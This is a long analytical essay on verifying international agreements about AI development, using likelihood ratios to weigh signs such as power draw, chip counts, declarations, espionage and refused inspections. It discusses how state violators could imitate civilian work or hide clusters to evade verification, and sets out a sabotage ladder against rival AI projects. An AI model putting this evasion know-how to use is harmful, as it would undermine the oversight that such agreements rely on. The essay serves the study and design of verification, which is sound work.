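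AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components and enabling technologies, which improve weapons but are not weapons themselves. In their appendix, they quickly rate several excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, which they rate low on distinguishability and high on integration. They don't count these as support for their theory because states have never seriously tried to limit them, so there is no failure to explain.

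The claim that AI falls in the dead zone is therefore a forecast by the researchers who developed the theory. They made it in the conclusion of *Dual Use Deception* and repeated it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The chapter adds two reasons for pessimism. AI could cut the time it takes to convert civilian equipment to military use from months to hours, because the owner would mostly have to retrain software. It could also remove physical differences that observers rely on. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a navy could fit missile launchers to an automated cargo ship that looks like any other.

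Volpe made part of this argument in 2019, when he considered how 3D printing might affect nuclear programmes. He argued that a new technology can make weapons easier to build, and can also change how easily other states tell a weapons programme from an energy programme. If printing helped weapons programmes pass as peaceful, honest states would lose their means of proving that their own programmes were peaceful, and nervous neighbours might arm or attack. But printing could also make the two kinds of programme easier to tell apart, because printers keep digital records that an honest state could show to inspectors.

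In *The GPT Dilemma*, an early application to modern AI, Alan Hickey of OpenAI (2024) looked at foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The paper rates distinguishability separately for different parts of the process. Algorithms get "very low", training data "low", computing power "low/medium", the software built around a model "medium", and the hardware the model controls "high". A missile is recognisable whichever model guides it, but a developer could adapt a medical diagnosis model to battlefield triage without any outward change.

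These ratings are one author's judgement, not measurements, but they suggest that "AI" is too broad a category for a single rating. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes a similar view of large computing clusters, placing them between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a fixed industrial installation with a large power supply, but outsiders can't easily see what its owner runs on it. The rating for AI therefore depends on what a rule bans, since very large training runs need a lot of visible equipment, while adapting a finished model for military planning involves data and software, which leave far fewer traces.

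### Five causes of overlap

Civilian and prohibited AI work can produce the same signs for at least five reasons: they need the same inputs, their owners have the same motives, they can share a building, the rules may not separate them clearly, and violators may imitate honest operators. Distinguishing these reasons is useful because they have different remedies.

Civilian and prohibited AI work share inputs, such as chips and cooling equipment, so their signs overlap even when nobody is hiding anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than nuclear material or even DNA synthesisers. The size of a site's power supply may not even show that the site does AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a cluster equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which is also typical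 of many other data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories.

The owners of civilian and prohibited AI projects also have the same motives for scale and secrecy. More computation during training tends to produce a better model, whatever the model is for, so both want a large cluster. Both have reason to protect their trained models as well as their expensive chips. Hickey notes that the numbers that make up a trained model fit into fairly small files, which a thief could copy without easily being noticed.

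The civilian and prohibited work may also take place in the same building. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The prohibited hypothesis requires only that an effort *include* forbidden work, so finding real civilian customers does little to disprove it. Inspectors met this problem in Germany after the First World War. The Allies told them to separate general machinery from machinery intended for making weapons, but many machines could serve either purpose. Vaynman and Volpe cite the firm Rhein-Metall, which produced artillery under cover of railway work.

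Sharing a cluster between permitted and prohibited work dilutes the evidence from inspections. Suppose a prohibited site spends 2% of its cluster's machine time on prohibited work, and an inspector sees what the cluster is running at one random moment. The inspector will see permitted work with a probability of 0.98 at this site and 1 at a civilian site, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98 and the check provides almost no evidence. If 100 independent checks all find permitted work, the combined ratio is about 0.13, which lowers the probability of prohibited work from 5% to about 0.7%. Getting that evidence requires looking inside the cluster 100 times at moments the operator cannot predict, which high integration makes governments unwilling to allow.

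An unclear rule can leave an analyst uncertain even when all the facts are known. Daley considers an agreement that requires states to declare any training run above a certain amount of computation. If a developer divides a run among several companies or countries, the rule has to specify whether to add the parts together. Developers can also give a model new abilities without a new training run, by letting it use more computation when it answers a question. A ban on military work can be similarly unclear about basic research, since much of it is useful to everyone. If two officials read the same complete logs and disagree about whether there was a violation, they need a better rule rather than more evidence.

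### What imitation does to a sign

Imitation differs from the other causes because somebody is working to produce it. A simple model shows how much damage it does. Let *c* be the probability of a sign at a civilian site, and *q* its probability at a prohibited site whose owner makes no effort to blend in. If a share *m* of violators behave exactly like civilians, then

P(sign | prohibited) = m·c + (1 − m)·q.

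Dividing by *c* gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = m + (1 − m)·q/c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sign appears at 5% of civilian sites and at 50% of prohibited sites that don't imitate civilian ones. The last column starts from the usual 5% probability of prohibited work.

| Share of violators who imitate | P(sign \| prohibited) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of prohibited work after finding the sign |
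|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 5.5 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.0725 | 1.45 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |

In the bottom row, compliant and violating actors behave alike, so observers cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. Game theorists call this pooling. In the rows above, pooling is incomplete and the sign keeps some value. The amount by which the ratio exceeds 1 is proportional to the share of violators who still behave differently, so it reaches zero only when all of them imitate civilians. A sign also keeps more of its value if it is very rare among civilians. With 80% imitators, the ratio would be 10.8 instead of 2.8 if the civilian rate were 1% instead of 5%.

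The model also limits how far an analyst can clear an innocent site. Suppose again that 80% of violators imitate civilians in every respect, and that the analyst looks for a long list of such signs and finds none. Suppose also that the signs are independent within each group of civilians, imitators and careless violators. Each missing sign makes a careless violator less likely, but an imitator is as likely as an honest company to show none of them. The combined likelihood ratio therefore can't fall below 0.8, however long the list is, and the probability of prohibited work falls only from 5% to about 4%.

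Catching the careless violators is much easier. If the analyst finds two of these signs, their combined ratio is about 21, and the probability rises to about 52%. So when most violators imitate civilian work, the analyst can reasonably accuse some sites but cannot offer much reassurance about the rest. This is a serious problem for an agreement, because its parties want reassurance at least as much as they want to catch cheats.

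The share of imitators can also change. Once violators learn which signs analysts look for, they have a reason to avoid them, so a published handbook of signs could become less useful over time. Honest companies can unintentionally weaken a sign too. If ordinary firms adopted the same precautions and the civilian rate rose from 5% to 25%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2, even if no violator imitated anyone.

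### Signals and indices

How many violators imitate a sign depends largely on how much effort or money it takes. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices. As *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* summarises it, signals are easily made expressions of what an actor intends, while indices are evidence of how the actor will behave that is too difficult or expensive to fake, or too closely tied to what the actor is.

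A ministry's announcement that its new data centre is civilian is a signal. A violator would make it as readily as an honest owner, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The university rental in the earlier example is harder to classify. A violator could easily arrange one small rental as cover, so that alone would be a weak sign of innocence. Handing over most of the cluster to outside researchers for several years would be closer to an index, because it would leave little capacity for anything else.

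The difficulty of faking evidence can also change. Hickey expects foundation models to make false information easier to produce, but also to help analysts combine data from many kinds of sensor. A deceiver would then have to falsify the satellite pictures, power readings and purchase records consistently, which is harder than falsifying one of them. Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

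### Whether overlap means that nothing can separate them

The two hypotheses may still be separable, because two signs that are useless individually can be useful together. Suppose an agreement requires owners to report what their clusters are doing. Among both civilian and prohibited sites, half report training models and half report answering customers' questions. Power readings show a training pattern at half the sites in each group. Neither the report nor the reading alone helps the analyst distinguish the groups. But suppose the report matches the reading at 95% of civilian sites and only 50% of prohibited ones. A mismatch then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of prohibited work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) sets up a similar test, comparing the power a site draws with what its declared workload would need and with what a hidden training run would need.

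Vaynman and Volpe expect that observers would need access to the inner workings of AI systems to find telling evidence, and that governments would refuse it for fear of exposing military and commercial secrets. Their argument is about what states will permit, not whether such evidence can be found, so it allows for methods that reveal a violation without revealing much else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* allows for no such methods, but the invented example shows that its conclusion doesn't follow from overlap alone.

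Daley is wary of relying on technical progress here, however. Better analysis lets a monitor detect more violations, but also lets it infer more secrets from the same data. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival more uncertain and more inclined to demand access. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The other main reply is that imitation is expensive and slow. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a metal warship disguised as a merchant ship, which needed substantial changes that made it worse at fighting. An AI developer who hides behind real customers has a similar problem, because serving them takes up computing capacity. If a prohibited training run would take 100 days on the whole cluster, and the cover story requires 80% of the capacity to go to customers, the run takes 500 days. In a fast-moving field, a model that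 arrives 400 days late may be worth much less. But this reply is weaker for small jobs. Adapting a finished model takes far less computation than training one from scratch, so a violator could do it alongside civilian work with hardly any delay.

The violator's budget also matters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Spending that much could be rational. If exposure would cost a government the equivalent of $10 billion, and imitating civilian work would cut the chance of exposure from 50% to 5%, the imitation is worth up to $4.5 billion to it. A great power might therefore pay a price that would deter almost any company, although negotiators could choose rules that raise that price.

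A violator would also have to keep up the imitation throughout the project, in front of everyone who might be watching. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that many governments may trust their own intelligence services to find the military facilities that matter, and so may not need to check civilian computing. It adds that some dangerous military uses of AI may not depend on any easily detected facility.

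## The case that intelligence services can still tell dangerous projects apart

A government can give a secret AI project the same fence, power line and customers as a commercial one, but its engineers still need instructions, a budget and a deadline, and somebody has to receive the results. A spy or an intercepted message can reveal these things even if the building looks ordinary. Some strategists therefore think national intelligence services can identify dangerous AI projects well enough to deter them, without waiting for a treaty.

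This argument often merges the question of whether a project exists with the question of what it is for. Suppose satellites find 95% of all large data centres, regardless of what happens inside them. That is excellent detection, but prohibited and civilian sites are equally likely to be found, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of purpose. Even locating every data centre in a country would not show a service which ones do prohibited work.

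### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known strategy of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It starts from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled such a system might dominate every other state, but it would endanger everybody if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to start building one.

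The three authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. MAIM needs no treaty, so there is no list of forbidden work. The prohibited hypothesis is instead that a project is "destabilizing", meaning roughly that it is a bid for dominance or risks a loss of control. A state can expect sabotage if any rival believes, rightly or wrongly, that its project poses an unacceptable risk.

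One example of an escalation ladder begins with spying on developers' workplace messages, staff devices and buildings. A state could then covertly steal a model, spoil its training or make its chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks, then wider hostilities.

The ladder relies on satellites to show that a project exists and on spying to show what it is for. Hendrycks and colleagues write that undeclared data centres are easy to detect in satellite images, and that a huge one would take three to five times as long to build underground. They also suggest finding out what AI developers' scientists are working on, and say that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, would be enough to do this at most companies.

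Public reports suggest that the spying is feasible. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes how intellectual property was stolen from a top American company's AI data centre, and a separate attack that could have shut another data centre down for months. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported that former officials told Congress US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

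But all of these cases concern American targets. They suggest that foreign services can learn a good deal about American projects, but are little evidence of how much American agencies can learn about Chinese ones. American agencies would presumably not publicize their successes, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence either way. The think tank IFP does recommend that these agencies improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development.

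Hendrycks and his co-authors propose using inspections as well as espionage to separate destabilizing projects from acceptable ones. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states enough leverage to demand inspections, which would spare data centres that only serve consumers. They also suggest that an AI system could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was creating a new destabilizing model. Their most direct evidence about purpose therefore requires the other government's cooperation, even though the strategy is meant to work without a treaty.

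### How much computing capacity could stay hidden

The most detailed public estimates of what a state could hide come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2040*, which the group released in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of the policies it recommends, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can monitor, so a covert project has to run on chips that one side has kept back.

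The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It assumes that China runs the effort competently and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It estimates that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI-relevant computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

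These estimates bear on whether a hidden project exists, since they cover how many chips could be missing from the inspected sites, but they don't show what those chips would be used for. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard. An effort could stay within the interval and still leave several signs that raise the odds of a hidden project without proving it.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in inspected sites. This figure is not directly comparable to the supplement's estimate, which is a share of the world's computing capacity rather than China's. If China held 15% of the world's capacity, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding about 9% of its own.

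Alexander also reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5% of the computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group assumed that the project exists and has the worst possible purpose, then calculated how long everyone else would have to find it, so the estimate is not evidence on either question.

That delay could help intelligence services a lot. Suppose, to use an invented number, that they have a 20% chance each year of discovering a covert project that exists. If the years are independent, the chance that it stays hidden for ten years is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. Ten years without a discovery would lower a 5% probability of a covert project to about 0.6%. But ten years of searching provide no more reassurance than one year if the project is in a tunnel that the services never think to search.

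The group itself is unsure about detection. One of its authors thinks the United States would very likely discover a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size assumed in one branch of the scenario, but is less confident of this without new verification technology. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A* that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Current estimates of hidden chips also vary widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025.

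The decade of delay also depends on computing capacity remaining the main constraint. Plan A makes AI research public, so a hidden project would learn of any much more efficient training method as soon as everyone else did. The plan is therefore meant to hold back such progress and let AI improve mainly through additional chips, which a hidden project can't obtain as easily as ideas.

In Plan A, a hidden cluster would be a violation whatever its purpose, like an undeclared enrichment plant. MAIM has no such rule, so a state that discovers a secret store of chips still has to decide what they are for.

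### Chips for a cloud service

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He imagines that China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and the United States sees the stockpiling and wrongly concludes that China is surging towards superintelligence. US officials activate their sabotage plans, China retaliates and the conflict escalates.

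In this example, American intelligence is right that the chips exist and may have counted them perfectly, but it is wrong about their purpose. A sharper satellite picture would not correct that error.

Some invented numbers show how the error arises. Suppose a bid for superintelligence would produce such a stockpile 90% of the time, and normal commercial demand would produce one 5% of the time. An analyst who considers only these two explanations gets a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the probability of a bid from a prior of 5% to about 49%. But a national cloud programme would also produce the stockpile 90% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that such a programme is under way when there is no bid, the probability of seeing the stockpile without a bid rises from 5% to 13.5%. The likelihood ratio then falls to 6.7 and the probability of a bid to about 26%.

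If the cloud programme were known to be real, and China would have launched it with or without a secret bid, the analyst would expect the stockpile either way. Its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the probability of a bid would stay near 5%. The most useful evidence to collect may therefore be a routine document, such as the cloud service's delivery schedule.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group under its chief, partly to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. The ministry could be doing this as part of a Chinese bid for superintelligence, but it could also be helping ordinary companies get around American export controls, which leave them short of chips. The secret purchases are therefore much weaker evidence of a bid than they would be if anyone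 could buy the chips openly.

### The harm from each kind of error

In Arnold's opposite case, American agencies might fail to notice that China had started using a powerful new model architecture, the basic design of an AI system. China could then reach superintelligence first and become too powerful to stop. In the stockpile case, by contrast, the agencies detect something but misread it. A service can also miss a dangerous project that it has detected, if it mistakes the project for a commercial one.

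How confident a government should be before it acts depends on how these harms compare. Suppose that letting a real bid succeed is *k* times as harmful as attacking an innocent project, that an attack always stops a real bid, and that attacking a guilty project has no other cost. If the probability of a bid is *p*, waiting has an expected cost of *p·k* and attacking has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Attacking then looks better when

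*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

| Harm of a missed bid, relative to a mistaken attack (*k*) | Probability at which attacking looks better | Likelihood ratio needed to get there from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19 |
| 5 | 17% | 3.8 |
| 19 | 5% | 1 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.38 |

In the third row, the government is about to attack before it has any evidence. In the last row, it would attack unless it had evidence of innocence with a ratio below 0.38. Outward signs may not provide such evidence. In the earlier example where 80% of violators imitated civilians, even a long list of missing signs could not bring the ratio below 0.8. People who think a missed bid would be catastrophic therefore have a special reason to want evidence that can clear an innocent project, since without it their own reasoning would lead them to attack that project.

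Arnold adds that each side may fear being attacked first. If Beijing thinks Washington suspects a bid, it may strike first, and Washington may reason the same way about Beijing. An attack can then become more likely even if neither side has learned anything new about the other's projects.

The main reply to this worry is that the model leaves out milder responses. A government that is 26% confident can spy more, ask questions or demand an inspection before it considers bombing anything, and the MAIM ladder includes several steps short of that. But covert sabotage can also be misread. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A developer whose chips start failing has to work out whether a foreign government or a bad batch is responsible, and it may accuse someone wrongly.

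Mistaken attacks are a practical concern because physical strikes on data centres have entered public debate. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a report in which a former Obama-era national security adviser urged the United States to start preparing drills in response to Chinese AI development. The proposed targets were data centres that might let China reach artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks.

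### What the satellites would miss

Arnold gives four reasons why observers might get these judgements wrong. They may watch the wrong things, progress may be too fast for them, the work may be spread across too many places, and spying may provoke a crisis.

His evidence for the first is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. By his account, R1 needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said the release surprised them. A service that tracks only chips and data centres could miss such an advance.

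The DeepSeek example is weaker evidence about secret projects than it looks, because DeepSeek released its models for anyone to download. American agencies may have been surprised because they weren't paying enough attention, which is easier to fix than a lack of evidence. Still, if they could miss an advance that a company was about to publish, they would be more likely to miss one that a state was trying to conceal.

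Recruiting a well-placed source can take years, but an AI project may change direction within weeks. Arnold doubts that spying and verification could keep up if an AI system improved itself to superintelligence in days or hours. Such rapid improvement would undermine MAIM even if the evidence were excellent, because it would arrive after the decision. Plan A avoids part of this problem by slowing everyone down first.

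On decentralisation, he counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites. He thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate than American ones because they have close ties to the state, which faces fewer limits on domestic surveillance. Beijing could therefore learn much more about American intentions than Washington could about Chinese ones, even if both ran the same observation programme.

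His last objection is that spying is also dual-use. An agent who breaks into a laboratory's messages to find out what it is building can also steal its methods or prepare to sabotage the work. The laboratory sees the same intrusion in each case, so it can't easily tell monitoring from theft or the start of an attack. During the Cold War the superpowers tolerated some spying on each other, but Arnold questions whether they would do so again if the stolen secrets could decide the race.

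### Human sources and intercepted plans

Defenders of intelligence services can accept much of this and still argue that critics focus too much on chips and buildings. A human source or an intercepted plan can be direct evidence of a project's purpose, and it is hard for a violator to tell its own staff the same things a civilian organisation would.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built up a large biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Its laboratories and fermenters were consistent with either purpose, so outside observation left the question open. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the weapons work. His account settled the question, but by then the programme had been running for more than fifteen years.

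Suppose a service has a 10% chance of obtaining a document that describes prohibited work if the work exists, and a 0.2% chance of obtaining one that seems to describe it if the work doesn't exist. The likelihood ratio is 50, so if the service initially puts the probability of prohibited work at 5%, finding such a document raises it to about 72%. Finding none lowers it only to about 4.5%, so this kind of spying is much better at revealing prohibited work than at ruling it out.

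The 0.2% false-alarm rate could also easily be too low. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball falsely told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and American agencies relied heavily on his account before the 2003 invasion. If fabricators, forgers and boastful officials raise the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 2%, the likelihood ratio falls to 5 and the document raises the probability only to about 21%.

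AI may affect both numbers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, forecasts that AI will make technical collection cheap while filling the world with disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will become more important. But it also says that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet and could make them scarcer.

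A genuine plan may also fail to distinguish between the hypotheses. The major American AI companies openly say that they want to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. A commercial laboratory is therefore about as likely as a secret state project to produce a memo stating this goal, and a stolen copy would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A plan to keep the finished system from rivals and use it to disable their defences would distinguish the hypotheses far better, but a government may not have written one yet. It could train a general model for commercial reasons and decide on a military use a year later. A reassuring report on the project's purpose would then be out of date, even if it was accurate when written.

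Even a government that has good evidence of a forbidden purpose may be unable to share it. Publishing an intercepted plan can reveal which system the intelligence service has broken into, or which official is its informant. If the government withholds the evidence, allies would have to take the accusation on trust, and the accused state could easily deny it.

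## The case for writing rules that make evidence more telling

A satellite picture is easier to publish than an intercepted plan, but it rarely shows what a building is for. Researchers who design systems for verifying compliance with agreements think the rules can make up for this. If an agreement forbids something visible in a picture, such as an unreported data centre, a government can demonstrate a breach without knowing the owner's purpose.

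The IAEA's full safeguards already treat undeclared enrichment plants this way. Other treaties have required states to keep military and civilian dual-use equipment apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the 1991 START treaty forbade the United States and the Soviet Union from basing intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities. In 1964, shared facilities had kept American analysts from telling the Soviet missile and space programmes apart.

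### The same fact before and after a duty to declare

In the invented world of 2,000 large data centres used earlier, 100 do prohibited work. At first there is only a voluntary register, which 5% of civilian owners and 1% of violators join. An agreement then requires every owner to declare their data centres. 99% of civilian owners comply, as do 40% of violators, who hide the prohibited work among permitted work.

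| Rule | Prohibited sites not on the register (of 100) | Civilian sites not on the register (of 1,900) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of prohibited work at an unregistered site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary register | 99 | 1,805 | 1.04 | 5.2% |
| Duty to declare | 60 | 19 | 60 | 76% |

The building, the chips and the satellite picture are the same in both rows, but the share of civilian owners missing from the register falls from 95% to 1%. This raises the highest possible likelihood ratio for a missing entry from about 1.05 to 100. Violators are also less likely to be missing in the second row, which by itself would make a missing entry weaker evidence, but the fall among civilian owners matters far more.

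A declared site is less suspicious than before, but it could still be doing prohibited work, as 40 of the 1,921 declared sites (about 2%) are.

Although the probability of forbidden work is 76%, the probability of a breach is 100%, because the 19 civilian owners have also broken the duty to declare. A government therefore doesn't need to judge intent to establish that someone broke the agreement, but it does need to when choosing between a reminder and sanctions.

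The analyst also has to know that the building contains a large AI cluster. Suppose that 921 mines, factories and other buildings draw as much power and are missing from the register because they have nothing to declare. Only 79 of the 1,000 unregistered buildings would then hold an undeclared cluster, so an analyst who sees only the power line would put the probability at about 8%. Still, the presence of a cluster is much easier to establish than the owner's purpose, since an inspector can walk in and look for chips.

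### Why honest owners declare and violators may not

The second row of the table depends on people's choices. Declaring has to be easy for honest owners and risky for violators, or the two groups will behave alike.

Let *d* be the cost of declaring, *p* the chance that somebody discovers an undeclared cluster, and *F* the penalty for not declaring it. An honest owner does better by declaring when

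*d* < *p·F*.

A violator has more to lose. Let *V* be the total loss if the forbidden work comes to light, and *r* the chance that checks at a declared site expose it. To keep things simple, assume that finding the violator's undeclared cluster always exposes the work. The violator then does better by staying off the register when

*p·V* < *d* + *r·V*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that declaring a site costs $1 million, and that an undeclared site has a 30% chance of being discovered, with a $50 million penalty. An honest owner declares, because $1 million is less than the expected penalty of $15 million. A violator would lose $1 billion if exposed, and the chance of exposure at a declared site is 60%. The violator hides, because the expected cost is $300 million for hiding and $601 million for declaring. A missing entry is informative because honest owners and violators choose differently.

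This separation is fragile. If declaring would leak trade secrets worth $20 million, the honest owner also stays off the register, and a missing entry is weak evidence of purpose. Better searching can also end the separation. If it raises the chance of discovery to 80%, hiding the cluster costs the violator an expected $800 million, so the violator declares it and hides the forbidden work inside. Most missing entries then come from honest owners who forgot to declare. The agreement still works better, because the violator now faces a 60% chance of exposure instead of 30%.

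Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational violator will choose to face whichever check is least likely to catch it, so a whole system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check.

Declaring is also risky for violators because it commits them to a detailed story. An engineer who knows of no violation may still know that a training run took place in March, not in June as declared. Without a declaration, there would be no stated date for the engineer to contradict. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could interview employees in a building the developer doesn't control and let them check the developer's claims about their own work.

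A government could probably make a lie less likely to be reported by confining the secret to people it trusts. If each of the 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper had an independent 1% chance of reporting a lie, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 20 accomplices, it would be about 18%, and each of them might well be less than 1% likely to report the lie.

### Three ways to divide declared from undeclared activity

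Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's distinction between whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete, and turn it into four tasks for AI. For declared work, inspectors check that owners did what they reported and that what they reported obeys the rules. An owner can report honestly and still fail the second check, for example by declaring that it released a model without a required approval and hoping nobody notices. For undeclared work, inspectors check that known clusters aren't running anything extra and that no clusters are missing from the register. The scheme covers only work that would occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months.

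*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that a state can easily show that it has something but has great difficulty showing that it doesn't. The report therefore proposes basing checks on declared sites, people and processes, where the claims are concrete, while searching for omissions in parallel. It also proposes using the limited supply of chips to set an upper bound on what could be missing.

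A count of missing chips can't be more exact than the sales records it relies on. Suppose those records put a million chips in a country and could be wrong by 2% either way. If inspectors account for 985,000, at most 35,000 are missing. If they account for the full million, 20,000 could still be missing. A secret chip factory would invalidate these figures. Harack and colleagues admit this, but add that money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for a hidden one.

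The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets much lower thresholds. It would put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The cluster limit follows from these thresholds, because a run on 16 H100 chips would reach the lower one in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one.

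The draft also requires the parties to assume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. This legal presumption spares the accuser from proving intent, but it is not evidence of intent. It would also apply to a laboratory that overshoots the limit because of a faulty estimate. That matters because the draft permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against projects that aim at superintelligence.

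All three proposals rely mainly on counting computing power, so they make evidence more telling for rules about large training runs than for most rules about weapons. Baker and colleagues note that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious work. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

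### Honest mistakes

A low threshold covers many more owners, so there will be many more mistakes. If an agreement covered 100,000 small clusters and 1% of honest owners missed the deadline or filled in the form wrongly, about 1,000 innocent clusters would be missing from the register. If violators hid another 60, the probability that a missing cluster was doing prohibited work would be under 6%, compared with 76% in the earlier example. Small clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure whether they could locate sites of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

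Well-written rules can remove some innocent explanations in advance. Without them, an owner with missing chips could say they broke or are on a lorry. The institute's draft treats broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and it requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. Honest owners would then seldom have chips they can't account for, so a shortfall would be stronger evidence.

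Giving people a chance to correct a mistake produces more evidence. The draft treaty requires an accused government to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. In the first example, 76% of the 79 undeclared sites do prohibited work. If 90% of the honest owners but only 10% of the violators responded by declaring the cluster and letting inspectors in, about 54 violators and 2 honest owners would not. The probability of prohibited work would rise to about 97% for the sites whose owners didn't respond this way. It would fall to about 26% for the others, even before the inspectors had looked at anything.

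Baker and colleagues would also begin with questions, then move to a closer investigation of the suspicious site, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of clusters in extreme cases, or partial penalties. They include partial penalties because a government might otherwise commit many small violations, each of which looks like a mistake. This order is sensible because the early steps place little burden on an honest owner and their results help decide whether the later ones are justified.

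### When refusing an inspection is evidence

If inspections place little burden on honest owners, owners who refuse them look guilty. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and could make the refusal itself a breach.

How much a refusal should count depends on what else the inspectors would see. The figures below are invented and start from the usual 5%.

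| Request | Compliant owners who refuse | Violators who refuse | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Probability of prohibited work after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection of an ordinary commercial site | 2% | 80% | 40 | 68% |
| Full inspection of a site with military secrets | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 8% |
| Narrow check of the same military site | 5% | 80% | 16 | 46% |

A refusal in the second row is nearly worthless as evidence, even though violators refuse just as often as in the first row. The same is true of a refusal by a company that fears for its trade secrets.

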